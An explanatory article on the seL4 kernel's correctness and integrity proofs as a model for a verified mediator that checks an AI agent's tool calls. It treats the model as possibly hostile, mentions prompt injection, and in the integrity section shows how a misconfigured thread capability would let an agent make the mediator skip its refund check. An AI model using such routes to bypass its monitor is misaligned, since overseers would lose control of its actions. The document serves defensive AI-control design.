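# The seL4 correctness proof as a precedent for a verified mediator around an AI agent

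## The seL4 kernel, AI agents and the mediator between a model and its tools

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of roughly ten thousand lines of code. In 2009 it became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness at the level of its code, meaning that a computer had verified every step of a mathematical argument that the code does only what its specification allows. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, that is, to programs that read files, send email or make payments when the model requests it. Some ordinary software always stands between the model and those tools, and it can refuse a request before anything happens. A program with that job is a mediator; security texts call it a reference monitor. Nobody knows how to prove that a large model will behave well, so several groups have proposed proving something about the mediator. seL4 is the natural precedent,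 being a small, security-critical program that constrains larger programs nobody has verified.

### Kernels, microkernels and seL4

An operating system divides a computer's hardware among the running programs and stops them from interfering with one another. Processors support this with two modes. Code in kernel mode has unrestricted control of memory and devices, while code in user mode can reach the hardware only as the operating system permits. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in kernel mode. No further barrier limits the damage from a flaw in the kernel, and an attacker who gets their own code to run in kernel mode controls the machine.

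The Linux kernel contains most of what the operating system offers, including file storage, networking and device drivers. Heiser (2025), one of the researchers behind seL4, writes in *The seL4 Microkernel* that the Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code, and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel keeps as little as possible in kernel mode. Jochen Liedtke, who started the L4 family to which seL4 belongs, set the usual criterion, which the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* repeats: a concept may stay inside the kernel only if moving it out would prevent the system from doing what it is required to do. Very few concepts meet this criterion, and seL4 does not implement files or network sockets. File systems and nearly all device drivers run as ordinary programs in user mode, each in its own compartment, while the kernel controls memory,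 processor time, interrupts and the channels between compartments. The version for 64-bit RISC-V processors had about 9,400 lines of code in January 2020.

A small kernel improves security even without a proof. Heiser cites a 2018 study by his own group, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of known Linux compromises in the most severe class and made another 55% less than critical. This is because a break-in to one component, such as the file system, would have stayed inside that component.

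Programs on seL4 access objects through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name an object and the operations the holder may perform on it. If Alice wants to run a program from the internet on one of her files, she can give it a capability to read that file and another to write to an output file, and the program can access nothing else she owns. Heiser notes that the holder of a capability cannot tell what object it really refers to, so a system designer can give Alice a capability that appears to be for a file but is actually for a channel to a security monitor. The monitor holds the real file capability, checks each operation she requests, performs the valid ones and ignores the rest. If a language model takes Alice's place, the monitor serves as a mediator between the model and its tools.

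A specification is a precise mathematical description of what a program may do. For a sorting routine, it could require the output to contain exactly the input's items, in ascending order. seL4's specification covers everything the kernel does apart from timing, and the central theorem is that the specification allows every behaviour of the C code.

People wrote the seL4 correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small trusted core checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. Isabelle lets an author postpone a step by writing "sorry" in its place. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the proof's official date, 29 July 2009, is the day the last "sorry" was removed. The code and the proofs have been open to anyone since 29 July 2014.

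The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including whatever the proof assumed. It includes all 20 million lines of the kernel for a program on Linux, but only about ten thousand lines, plus the processor, for a program on seL4. Calling a component "trusted" means that its failure would break the guarantee, not that the component is reliable.

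### How an agent acts

Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A developer's application sends the model a user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable account of the arguments the tool takes. The model can answer in prose or with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. If it returns a call, the application reads the call, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which replies with another call or its final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence. In its example, a model receives a question about the weather in Paris, returns a call to a weather tool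 with Paris as the argument, and uses the temperature it gets back to write the answer.

For example, when a customer writes that an order arrived broken, the model may return a call to a refund tool with an order number and an amount. This call is only structured text. Money leaves the account when a program reads that text and contacts the payment system.

Tools differ widely in how much a single call can request. A refund tool might take two arguments, and OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values the application already has, such as the order number, but to supply them in code. A single call to a shell tool, for which Anthropic publishes a standard schema, can request almost anything the computer can do. Calls also differ in where they run. Most run in the developer's own application, but web search, web fetching and code execution can run on Anthropic's servers,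 where the model may go through several rounds of calls and results before the developer's application sees any of them.

The mediator checks each tool call the model requests against a policy before the call runs, and allows or blocks it. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker describes a commercial arrangement of this kind. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network controls let it send data only to a gateway, which holds the tools and enforces the policy. His example policy allows only one refund per order, for no more than the original purchase price. If the gateway enforces that policy, the maximum possible loss is the same whether or not the model follows a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the model reads.

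To enforce a limit of one refund per order, the mediator has to record earlier refunds, so a policy may depend on that history as well as on the arguments of the current call. (The rule Brooker gives in code is simpler, and permits one named user to make refunds under 500.) *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that must follow each change to an event immediately with one email to every attendee. Each tool call is evaluated independently of the agent before it runs.

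### Anderson's reference monitor

This kind of checkpoint is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the findings of an expert panel on the problem. The threat that worried the panel was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run arbitrary programs. Its proposed defence was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson attached three requirements:

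- The monitor must be tamper-proof, since a check that a user can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism themselves and have to meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can vouch for. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

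Anderson tried these on a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not rescue the design, because it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, far too many to analyse. Nor could attack exercises substitute for analysis. A team of testers that breaks in has found a flaw, whereas a team that fails has left the security of the system unknown. (In 1972 the second case was hypothetical. Every known team had got in.)

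The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), equates "small enough" with being "capable of being proved to be correct". Thirty-seven years later, seL4 became the first general-purpose kernel with such a proof for its actual code.

Security researchers have since applied the idea to agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, argues that the software around an agent must cope safely with any request from the model, just as a kernel must with any request from a hostile program. The trusted base contains the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, but not the model or most tools. The monitor can consist of several checkpoints, provided that together they intercept every security-relevant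 action before it runs and nothing can bypass them. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a gateway for agents' tool calls into an operating-system kernel, also starts from Anderson's requirements.

### Why nobody can specify the model

Proving the model itself safe, the obvious alternative to verifying a mediator, is difficult because a proof needs a mathematical statement of the property to be proved. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists such a statement, along with a model of the system, among the requirements for formal verification. The statement takes one line for a sorting routine, but nobody can write one for a network that recognises handwritten digits, because it would have to define in logic, pixel by pixel, which images show an eight. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) identifies this as the primary obstacle in the field, since the property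 has to be a fairly simple formula relating the network's inputs to its outputs, and the properties people care about seldom have that form.

Researchers have tried using example data as the specification, by proving that every image within a small distance of a labelled example gets the same label. This leaves open what should happen to images that are not close to any example, and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that every method built on example data has this limitation, whatever the proof technique. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification* suggests replacing the missing formula with a second, specialised network, so that a concept nobody can define means whatever that network recognises. This makes a proof possible but leaves open whether the second network is accurate.

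A language model that runs an agent is much further from having a specification than a digit classifier is. Its input can be any text, and the right output depends on what the user meant and on the state of the outside world. One can state narrow properties of such a model, but there is no checkable formula for what it should output on every input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a dilemma between natural language, which is expressive but ambiguous, and formal specifications, which are precise but hard to write for open-ended tasks. It suggests a compromise in which the agent must accomplish the user's goal but never delete files outside the working directory. There is no formula for accomplishing the goal, but the limit on deletion can be stated in terms of file paths, and a program can enforce it without any information about the goal.

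### The argument from precedent

In June 2014, a month before seL4's code became public, a contributor to the forum thread *seL4, secure operating system kernel is being open-sourced* suggested that seL4 with a second verified layer on top would be "the perfect base for a boxed AI software stack". The thread also includes the standard caution that such systems are only proven to work as specified. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) make the idea of confining AI with verified software much more explicit. They propose verifying the software between the model and the world, with a proof that covers every action the model could emit.

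The argument is that seL4 shows a machine-checked proof is possible for a small program that constrains larger, unverified ones. A mediator is such a program, so proving one correct could give the same kind of assurance that an agent will not cause certain harms, however capable or hostile its model is. This conclusion depends on seven premises.

1. The mediator is small and people can specify it. Comparing a tool call with a list of rules is a task someone can describe exactly, even when the model that produced the call has no description.

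2. The proof need assume nothing about the model. It treats the model as a source of any action whatever, which verification tools call havoc. *Right to History* (2026), a design for keeping reliable records of what agents do, starts from the same position: agents "may produce arbitrary output", and only a small kernel has to be right. (The machine-checked proof of that kernel is still future work.)

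3. Every effect passes through the mediator. This is complete mediation, Anderson's "always invoked"; Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity. A refund limit at the gateway is no protection if the agent has another route to the payment system.

4. The mediator knows what each action does. What it receives is the name of a tool and some arguments, while the policy exists to control effects. For a refund of 40 dollars the two nearly coincide. For a shell command, the mediator would have to work out from a line of text what will change on the machine.

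5. The policy excludes the harms people fear. A proof can establish that the mediator follows its policy, so each harm has to be expressible in terms of actions, arguments and history. Moon and Varshney think this holds for unauthorised network traffic, theft of a model's weights, irreversible payments and the destruction of files. They place deception and untruthfulness outside the method's reach.

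6. The layers beneath the mediator work. A mediator runs on an operating system and a processor, usually after a compiler has translated it, and a fault in any of these could undo what the proof established. seL4's own proofs take correct hardware as an assumption.

7. Someone can pay for the proof and keep it up. The seL4 project accepts a change to the main version of the kernel only if the proofs still hold or someone updates them. A mediator would need similar upkeep whenever a change to its code, its tools or its policy affected what the proof covers.

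## What functional correctness means and what was proved

In 2009 the seL4 team proved functional correctness, the property that every behaviour of the code is one its specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) say in *seL4*, the paper that reported the proof, that the result lets them predict exactly what the kernel will do in any situation. That is much more than testing can offer, but the kernel could still have bugs in the everyday sense.

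### Functional correctness compared with other checks

*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (2010), a shorter version of the same paper, uses one line of C to show the limits of testing. If x is less than y, the line sets z to x/y; otherwise it sets z to y/x. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16 cover both branches and pass, but the line divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1 or when x = −1 and y = 0. Any competent tester would think of those inputs, but nobody can be sure of thinking of all the bad inputs to ten thousand lines. A proof has to show that the divisor is never zero on either branch, whatever the integers are. The attempt fails immediately because y can be zero when x is less than y.

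A proof of functional correctness shows that a program does what its specification says. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, usually for particular kinds of error, and memory-safe languages prevent a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, but neither establishes that the program does its job. Suppose a kernel function is meant to hand out a free slot in a table but always returns slot 3. The function is memory-safe because it never touches an invalid address, but it will sooner or later give the same slot to two programs. A proof of functional correctness would fail because the specification allows only free slots.

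The specification itself can be wrong. Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's point that their proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that the specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and uses concepts that are easier to reason about, which makes it a better place to look for mistakes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that no proof can show that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. If a policy set the wrong refund limit, a mediator proved correct against it would enforce that wrong limit.

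For this reason the seL4 developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface does what they intended. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, more than 15 years of tests and deployment have revealed no functional-correctness defects in verified code. Mature configurations without a proof have had defects in the same period, so careful programming alone doesn't explain the record.

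### The layers of the proof

The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, shows how they differ. (A thread is a running program, or one strand of it.)

The abstract specification describes what the kernel does, not how it does it. It gives the exact format of each request a program can make, the errors the kernel may report and the effect of each operation. Where several results would be acceptable, it allows all of them. It specifies only that the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or else the idle thread.

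The executable specification describes how the kernel works. In it, the scheduler searches queues of threads from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first ready thread. Structures that are sets or trees in the abstract specification become linked lists.

This middle layer began as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that is fairly easy to translate into logic. The operating-system developers could write Haskell without learning Isabelle, and they connected the prototype to a hardware simulator so that real user programs could run on it. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle. An error in this translation could not invalidate the theorem, because the proof is about the Isabelle text and the C code.

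The third layer is the C code, which the team wrote by hand from the Haskell prototype. They could not ship the prototype itself because Haskell programs need a runtime much larger than the kernel, and its automatic memory clean-up can cause unpredictable delays. To reason about the C code, they first needed a precise account of what C programs mean. A parser by team member Michael Norrish turns each C function into a definition in Isabelle, where memory is a function from addresses to bytes.

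| Layer | Size in 2009 | Proof connecting it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, from 5,700 of Haskell | 110,000 lines |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | 55,000 lines |

Each connecting proof establishes refinement, which means that everything the more detailed description does is allowed by the more abstract one. M_A, M_E and M_C denote the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code, each treated as a state machine. The first theorem is that M_E refines M_A, and the second is that M_C refines M_E. Refinement is transitive, so M_C refines M_A.

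All three machines also include the programs that run on the kernel, and all three represent them in the same way. Between kernel calls, a program may change any memory or register it has access to, in any way. The theorem therefore covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs without describing any of them. The arbitrary-model assumption for AI agents treats the AI model as the proof treats a user program.

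The two proofs caught different kinds of mistake. The first led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, roughly half of them related to design errors, such as a missing check on input from a user program. The second uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and early use had found only 16. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For instance, the interrupt controller on the Arm processor returns 0xFF to signal that no interrupt is waiting, but one place in the code checked for zero instead. Though simple, many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

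### Forward simulation

The kernel can run for arbitrarily long, so nobody can compare every possible run with the specification. Forward simulation reduces the task to comparing single steps.

For example, a small allocator might have eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. In the abstract specification, the state is the set of free slots, currently {2, 5}. The "allocate" operation may return any member of the set, and removes the one it returns. If the set is empty, it reports an error. The code instead stores a bitmap, a row of eight bits in which 1 means free, so its current state is 00100100. To allocate, it scans from the left, returns the position of the first 1 and changes that bit to 0.

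The proof begins with a relation R between the two kinds of state. Here R holds between a set and a bitmap when every slot i is in the set exactly when bit i is 1. For example, it holds between {2, 5} and 00100100.

| | Abstract specification | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | {2, 5} | 00100100 |
| What "allocate" can do | return 2 and leave {5}, or return 5 and leave {2} | return 2 and leave 00000100 |
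| Matching step | return 2 and leave {5} | return 2 and leave 00000100 |

The code has returned 2. The specification also allows returning 2, which leaves it in state {5}. Both then give the caller the same answer, and R holds again between {5} and 00000100. The code never has to return 5, the specification's other option, because refinement only requires that the specification allow every step the code takes.

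The proof has to make this argument for all states at once. Suppose R holds between some set and some bitmap, and the code finds its first 1 at position i. By R, slot i is in the set, so the specification may return it too. The code then clears bit i and nothing else, while the specification removes i and nothing else, so R still holds. If the code finds no 1, then by R the set is empty, and both sides report an error. In general, writing σ for an abstract state and s for a state of the code, the condition is:

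> If R(σ, s) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds.

The 2010 version adds that R must be equality for whatever is visible from outside the kernel. Otherwise, R could relate two states that look different to a user program.

R holds when the system starts. If R holds after n steps, the condition guarantees that the specification has a step matching the code's step n + 1, and that R still holds afterward. By induction, every run of the code, however long and whatever calls it includes, has a run of the specification with the same visible results.

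If the programmer forgets to clear the bit, the code still returns 2, which is correct, so a test of a single call would pass. But the bitmap is still 00100100 while the abstract set is {5}, so R doesn't hold and the proof fails at the faulty step. In use, the mistake would show only at the next call, which would return 2 again.

The condition restricts only the steps the code completes, so code that hangs forever would satisfy it. Klein and colleagues therefore proved separately that every kernel call terminates, and used a stronger form of simulation that also rules out crashes and undefined behaviour.

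### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Suppose the allocator also keeps a count of free slots, so that it can report an error without scanning when the count is zero. The simulation argument now fails, because it has to cover every pair of related states, including one where the bitmap is 00100100 but the count is zero. In that state the code would report that nothing is free, which the specification forbids. The state never arises, but the proof has to establish this. It needs the invariant that the count equals the number of 1s in the bitmap, and someone must prove that every operation preserves it.

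In a kernel, "every operation" includes many that are unrelated to the allocator, because C code can write through a pointer to almost any address. Klein and colleagues give the example of a list of waiting threads. The proof must show that the functions that edit the list keep it well-formed, and that no other pointer operation in the kernel accidentally damages it.

Proving more than 150 invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement, and comparing the two specifications took at most 20%. A UCLA team in the 1970s, which finished only a fifth of its kernel proofs, had also found that invariants were most of the work. Some of seL4's invariants are simple, for instance that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Others require that a reference always leads to an object of the right type, or that a linked list has correct back links. The hardest invariants are about how seL4's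 own algorithms work.

One of these algorithms decides when the kernel may reuse a region of memory. It is safe only if nothing anywhere in the system still refers to an object in that region, and searching all of memory would be far too slow. seL4 instead records which capabilities were derived from which, in a tree, and looks only at whether the capability for the region has any descendants. This quick local test is enough because of a chain of invariants:

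1. If an object contains references to other objects, some capability to it exists.
2. A capability to an object inside the region is a descendant of the region's own capability.
3. If one object refers to another, the second holds enough information to find the first.

If the region's capability has no descendants, the second invariant implies that no capability leads to an object inside the region. The first invariant then implies that the objects there contain no references. The third rules out references from outside the region, because any object inside that they led to would have to contain information leading back. The proof uses these invariants to show that the kernel can safely skip the search.

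The team proved the invariants on the two specifications, and the second refinement transferred them to the C code, so the C layer needed no separate invariants. This saved a good deal of work, because reasoning about C is slower than reasoning about the executable specification.

A mediator with a simple policy should need far fewer invariants. But the refund gateway's limit of one refund per order still depends on the invariant that the stored record contains every refund the gateway has allowed. Every operation that changes the record, including any that deletes old entries, would have to preserve that invariant.

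### What the theorem excludes

Many familiar kinds of programming error cannot occur in verified seL4 code if the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the unverified code hold. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* calls their absence a by-product of the proof.

- Buffer overflows: the team had to prove that every array access stays within bounds. Attackers often use overflows to make a kernel run their own code, and this fails for a second reason as well, since the specification contains no step in which the kernel does so.
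- Null and mistyped pointers: Isabelle demands a proof, at each use of a pointer, that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned. The invariants about types establish that it leads to the right kind of object.
- Undefined behaviour in C: the C standard gives no meaning to a division by zero or to a shift by too many bits. Each operation that could go wrong in this way also comes with a condition to prove.
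- System calls that never return: these are impossible because of the separate termination proof. A bad device driver can still hang, but the kernel will not hang with it.
- Crashes caused by malformed requests: the specification includes the error reply for each kind of invalid argument, and by refinement the code must give that reply.
- Memory leaks: here much of the credit goes to the design. User programs supply the memory for kernel objects out of their own allowance, so a program can run out of memory but the kernel cannot.

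Some security properties do not follow from functional correctness. The 2010 version says that the model may be too coarse to show information leaking through covert channels, such as the time an operation takes, and that the proof does not show seL4 to be "secure for all purposes". Integrity and confidentiality, which concern what one program can change or learn without authority, needed separate theorems.

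### A kernel designed for proof

The team wrote seL4 from scratch while the proof was under way, rather than verifying an existing kernel. They changed the design when a proof looked too hard.

Concurrency was the largest threat to the proof, because a proof has to cover what might happen at every point where an interrupt can break into an operation. The verified kernel runs on one processor core and keeps interrupts switched off for nearly all of its work. Most operations are short enough for this to do no harm, but deleting an object can take a long time, so the code checks for a waiting interrupt at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it records how far the deletion has got, leaves the kernel, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again. Kernel operations never overlap, so the proof can treat each as a single uninterrupted sequence.

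The developers also moved decisions about how to divide up memory out of the kernel and into user programs. The kernel only carries out the division safely. Klein and colleagues could therefore prove that the mechanism works without proving that the allocation policy makes sense. They note that the allocation program remains in the trusted base, although people can now verify it separately.

The C code also had to follow rules. Programmers could not take the address of a local variable, call a function through a pointer or use "goto". Where the hardware required several values packed into one machine word, a small tool generated both the C code for this and the proof that it was correct.

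Such restrictions might have made the kernel slow. The UCLA project had reported a tenfold slowdown from the simplifications its proof required. In 2009, sending a message from one program to another on seL4 took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a commercial L4 kernel with hand-written assembly code on the same hardware. The seL4 figure was for the fast path, an optimised route for the most common messages, which the proof did not yet cover. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a proof of the fast path too.

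Developers of a mediator could adopt most of these rules with little difficulty. They may find it harder to accept handling one request at a time, since a gateway that serves many agents would normally process their calls in parallel.

### From C to machine code

A processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from C. The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, GCC, translated the kernel correctly and used the same interpretation of C as the proof. Neither was certain, because GCC is far larger than seL4 and the C standard is ambiguous in places.

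One remedy would have been CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story*, gives two reasons against it: the kernel would have run more slowly, and CompCert's proof uses a different logic and a different reading of C, so it would not have joined up with the existing theorems. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), left GCC alone and checked what it had produced. Their method works in four stages:

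1. Norrish's parser supplies the meaning of each C function in Isabelle, exactly as in the earlier proof. A converter turns it into a graph of simple steps.
2. A decompiler reads the machine code and extracts from it a mathematical function. It works in HOL4, another proof assistant, with a detailed model of Arm processors from the University of Cambridge, and proves that the extracted function matches the machine code according to that model.
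3. A second converter turns the extracted function into a graph of the same kind.
4. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, compare the graphs one function at a time.

For example, GCC translates a C function that averages two numbers by returning (i + j) / 2 into an addition and a shift of the bits one place to the right. The comparison tool uses a solver to search for values of i and j for which the two versions give different results. If the solver proves there are none, the versions agree for all inputs. This check is not enough for loops of unlimited length, so for those the tool looks for a relation between the C loop and the machine-code loop and proves by induction that it continues to hold as the loops run, much as in forward simulation.

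The method covered every function in the earlier proof at GCC's first optimisation level, -O1, and most of them at -O2, seL4's usual setting. Using -O1 made system calls 15 to 20% slower. The result also removes the need to trust the C parser, because a misreading of C would pass the comparison only if the compiler shared it, and the machine code would then still do what the proof requires. It does require some trust in the comparison tool, and the conversion in the third stage has no proof.

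The tool first worked only for 32-bit Arm processors. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, announced its extension to 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor architecture. This was a substantial step because the number of cases a solver may have to consider grows exponentially with the length of a machine word. In September 2025 Spinale listed changes in both seL4 and GCC that the tool still had to catch up with, and described a rewrite that was only partly finished. A developer who compiles today's seL4 with a recent GCC therefore cannot assume that the binary proof applies.

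### Which configurations have proofs in late 2026

Developers build seL4 for a particular processor and set of options, and these choices change the C code that gets compiled. Each proof therefore applies to a specific configuration. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with announcements from Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the proof work. In hypervisor mode, the kernel can host whole guest operating systems such as Linux.

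| Configuration | Functional correctness of the C code | Further proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit | Yes, with fast path | Integrity, confidentiality, machine code, system set-up |
| Arm 32-bit, hypervisor mode | Yes, with fast path | None |
| Arm 64-bit (AArch64), hypervisor mode | Yes, with fast path | Integrity; confidentiality since August 2026 |
| RISC-V 64-bit | Yes; fast path in progress | Integrity, confidentiality; machine code in 2021 |
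| x86 64-bit | Yes, without fast path | None |
| MCS, RISC-V 64-bit | Yes, since June 2026 | None |
| MCS, Arm 64-bit | In progress | None |
| MCS, Arm 32-bit | No; executable specification only | None |
| Multicore, any processor | No | None |

The MCS rows concern mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical and less important programs share a processor. The MCS options let a designer limit how much processor time each program gets. Heiser's example is a network driver that may use 2 microseconds in every 10, so it responds quickly but leaves a critical control loop enough time to meet its deadlines. The feature changes large parts of the kernel, and in March 2026 Heiser expected its verification to finish in 2027. Proofcraft announced the functional-correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026 and is now porting it to 64-bit Arm. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version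 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the MCS proofs uncovered several of the defects that the July release fixed.

The lack of a multicore proof is the most important gap for anyone who wants to run seL4 on a server. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, qualified the claim that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel with "only when running on a single core". Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. Programs can then use several cores, while each copy of the kernel stays close to the sequential program that people already know how to verify. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules this project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

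The proof's hardware coverage is also uneven. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a proof configuration for nearly all the Arm boards, but for only one RISC-V board, the HiFive Unleashed. It lists none for 32-bit x86. On 64-bit x86, the architecture of most servers, the proof does not cover hypervisor mode. An operator who ran an agent in a Linux virtual machine on such a server, with seL4 underneath, would be using an unverified configuration.

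## Integrity and confidentiality for programs that may do anything

A kernel can meet its specification and still leak one program's secrets to another. The allocator in the forward-simulation example had slots 2 and 5 free, and its specification allowed it to return either. Suppose the code returns 2 when a certain bit in another program's memory is 0, and 5 when it is 1. Both results meet the specification, so the refinement proof succeeds, but any program that requests a slot learns the bit.

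A specification can also require a leak. seL4 destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability to it, so the result of a deletion depends on whether another program still holds a capability to the same object. That other program can send a signal by keeping its capability or giving it up. The C code implemented this behaviour correctly, but Murray, Matichuk and colleagues report in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013) that nobody had explicitly considered the problem before they tried to prove that seL4 protects confidentiality.

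Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that functional correctness alone does not stop a program from using permitted calls in clever ways to bypass the kernel's protections. The seL4 developers therefore also proved integrity, which limits what a program can change, and confidentiality, which limits what it can learn. Both proofs are about the abstract specification, and the refinement proofs extend the results to the C code.

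### The access-control graph

What a program can do on seL4 depends mostly on its capabilities. A large system may contain hundreds of thousands of these, so Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), stated their theorem in terms of a much smaller graph. The system's designer gives every program and kernel object a label. A program normally shares a label with its private memory, while anything that two programs both use has a label of its own. Arrows between labels represent authority, of the following kinds:

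- Read and Write apply to pages of memory.
- Send and Receive apply to endpoints, the kernel objects through which programs exchange messages.
- Grant lets a program send capabilities along with a message.
- Reset comes with every endpoint capability and can evict a program that is waiting at the endpoint.
- Control (called Everything in 2011) stands for all other authority. The theorem treats it as complete power over the target.

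The theorem requires auth(s) ⊆ G, where G is the graph and auth(s) is all the authority that exists in state s, written as arrows between labels. G must therefore include even authority that is easy to overlook. For example, a program that is waiting to finish sending a message can still finish after losing its capability to the endpoint, because the kernel does not check for the capability again.

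The graph must also be well-formed for the program that is currently running, which Sewell and colleagues call the subject. This involves four conditions:

1. The subject has no Control over any other label.
2. The subject has every kind of authority over itself.
3. If one program has Grant authority to an endpoint and another can receive from it, each has Control over the other.
4. If an interrupt can send a message to some label, the subject can too.

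The third condition is necessary because a program that sends a capability can later take it back, which gives it some power over the receiver's store of capabilities. Together, the first and third conditions prevent the subject from exchanging capabilities with a program under another label. The fourth condition is a simplification. An interrupt can arrive during any program's turn, and in the theorem the interrupt's effects count as those of whichever program was running.

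### The integrity theorem

Sewell and colleagues proved two statements about a kernel call that takes the system from state s to state s′ while subject p is running:

Integrity means that if auth(s) ⊆ G and G is well-formed for p, then every difference between s and s′ is a change that G allows p to make. Authority confinement means that, under the same conditions, auth(s′) ⊆ G.

Authority confinement ensures that the first condition holds again at the next call. Integrity is transitive, so two permitted changes in a row together make a permitted change. The limits therefore hold for any number of calls, provided G is well-formed for every program that runs. Between calls, a program can write only to memory that its page tables make writable, and the kernel controls the page tables.

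In the refund gateway, for example, the agent, the mediator and the payment program could run as three separate programs on seL4. They would share two endpoints, Requests and Orders, and one page of memory, Replies.

| Program | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Agent | Send to Requests; read Replies |
| Mediator | Receive from Requests; read and write Replies; send to Orders |
| Payments | Receive from Orders |

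G has one arrow for each of these, plus Reset for each endpoint capability and every program's authority over itself. It has no Grant arrows and no Control arrows between different labels. If the kernel's own timer is the only source of interrupts, G is well-formed for all three programs. The theorem then limits what can change while the agent runs:

| Part of the system | What the agent can change |
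|---|---|
| The agent's own memory | Anything |
| Requests | The queue of waiting programs |
| Mediator | If it is waiting at Requests, the agent can deliver a message to it or end its wait |
| Replies | Nothing |
| Orders and Payments | Nothing |

The agent therefore cannot alter the mediator's code, its refund limit or its record of earlier refunds. It also cannot send an order to Payments, because it has no capability to Orders.

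Suppose the program that sets up the system mistakenly gives the agent a capability to the mediator's thread. This capability lets its holder overwrite the thread's registers, including the one that determines which instruction runs next. The agent can then make the mediator jump past the check and send an order for any amount. The kernel is still functionally correct, since its specification allows the holder of a thread capability to do this. However, the integrity theorem no longer applies. If G lacks a Control arrow from the agent to the mediator, then auth(s) ⊆ G is false. If the designer adds the arrow, G is not well-formed for the agent.

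A less obvious mistake would be to add Grant to the agent's capability for Requests so that the agent can pass the mediator a file along with a request. This breaks the third condition. In 2011, even seL4's shortcut for sending a request and waiting for the reply gave the client so much authority over the server that both had to share a label. *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) lists separate kinds of authority, Call and Reply, for such exchanges.

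For a system whose layout never changes, Brecknell recommends checking well-formedness with a tool and using a trustworthy loader to set the system up. Systems that change need more work. Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different security classifications. Its router is an untrusted, full copy of Linux. At each switch, a small router manager destroys the router and starts a fresh one with access to the other network. The manager needs Control over the router and access to both networks, so the graph is not well-formed for it. The theorem limits every step by the other programs, but the manager's own steps require a separate proof. A mediator that starts agents or hands them new capabilities would also need a separate proof for its own steps.

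### The confidentiality theorem

Integrity does not prevent a program from reading or inferring another program's data. Murray and colleagues proved a confidentiality theorem for partitions, which are groups of programs with their own memory and kernel objects. They assume that all user programs are malicious once the system has started, and that these programs work together and know the code and configuration of the entire system. The programs lack only knowledge of what other partitions contain.

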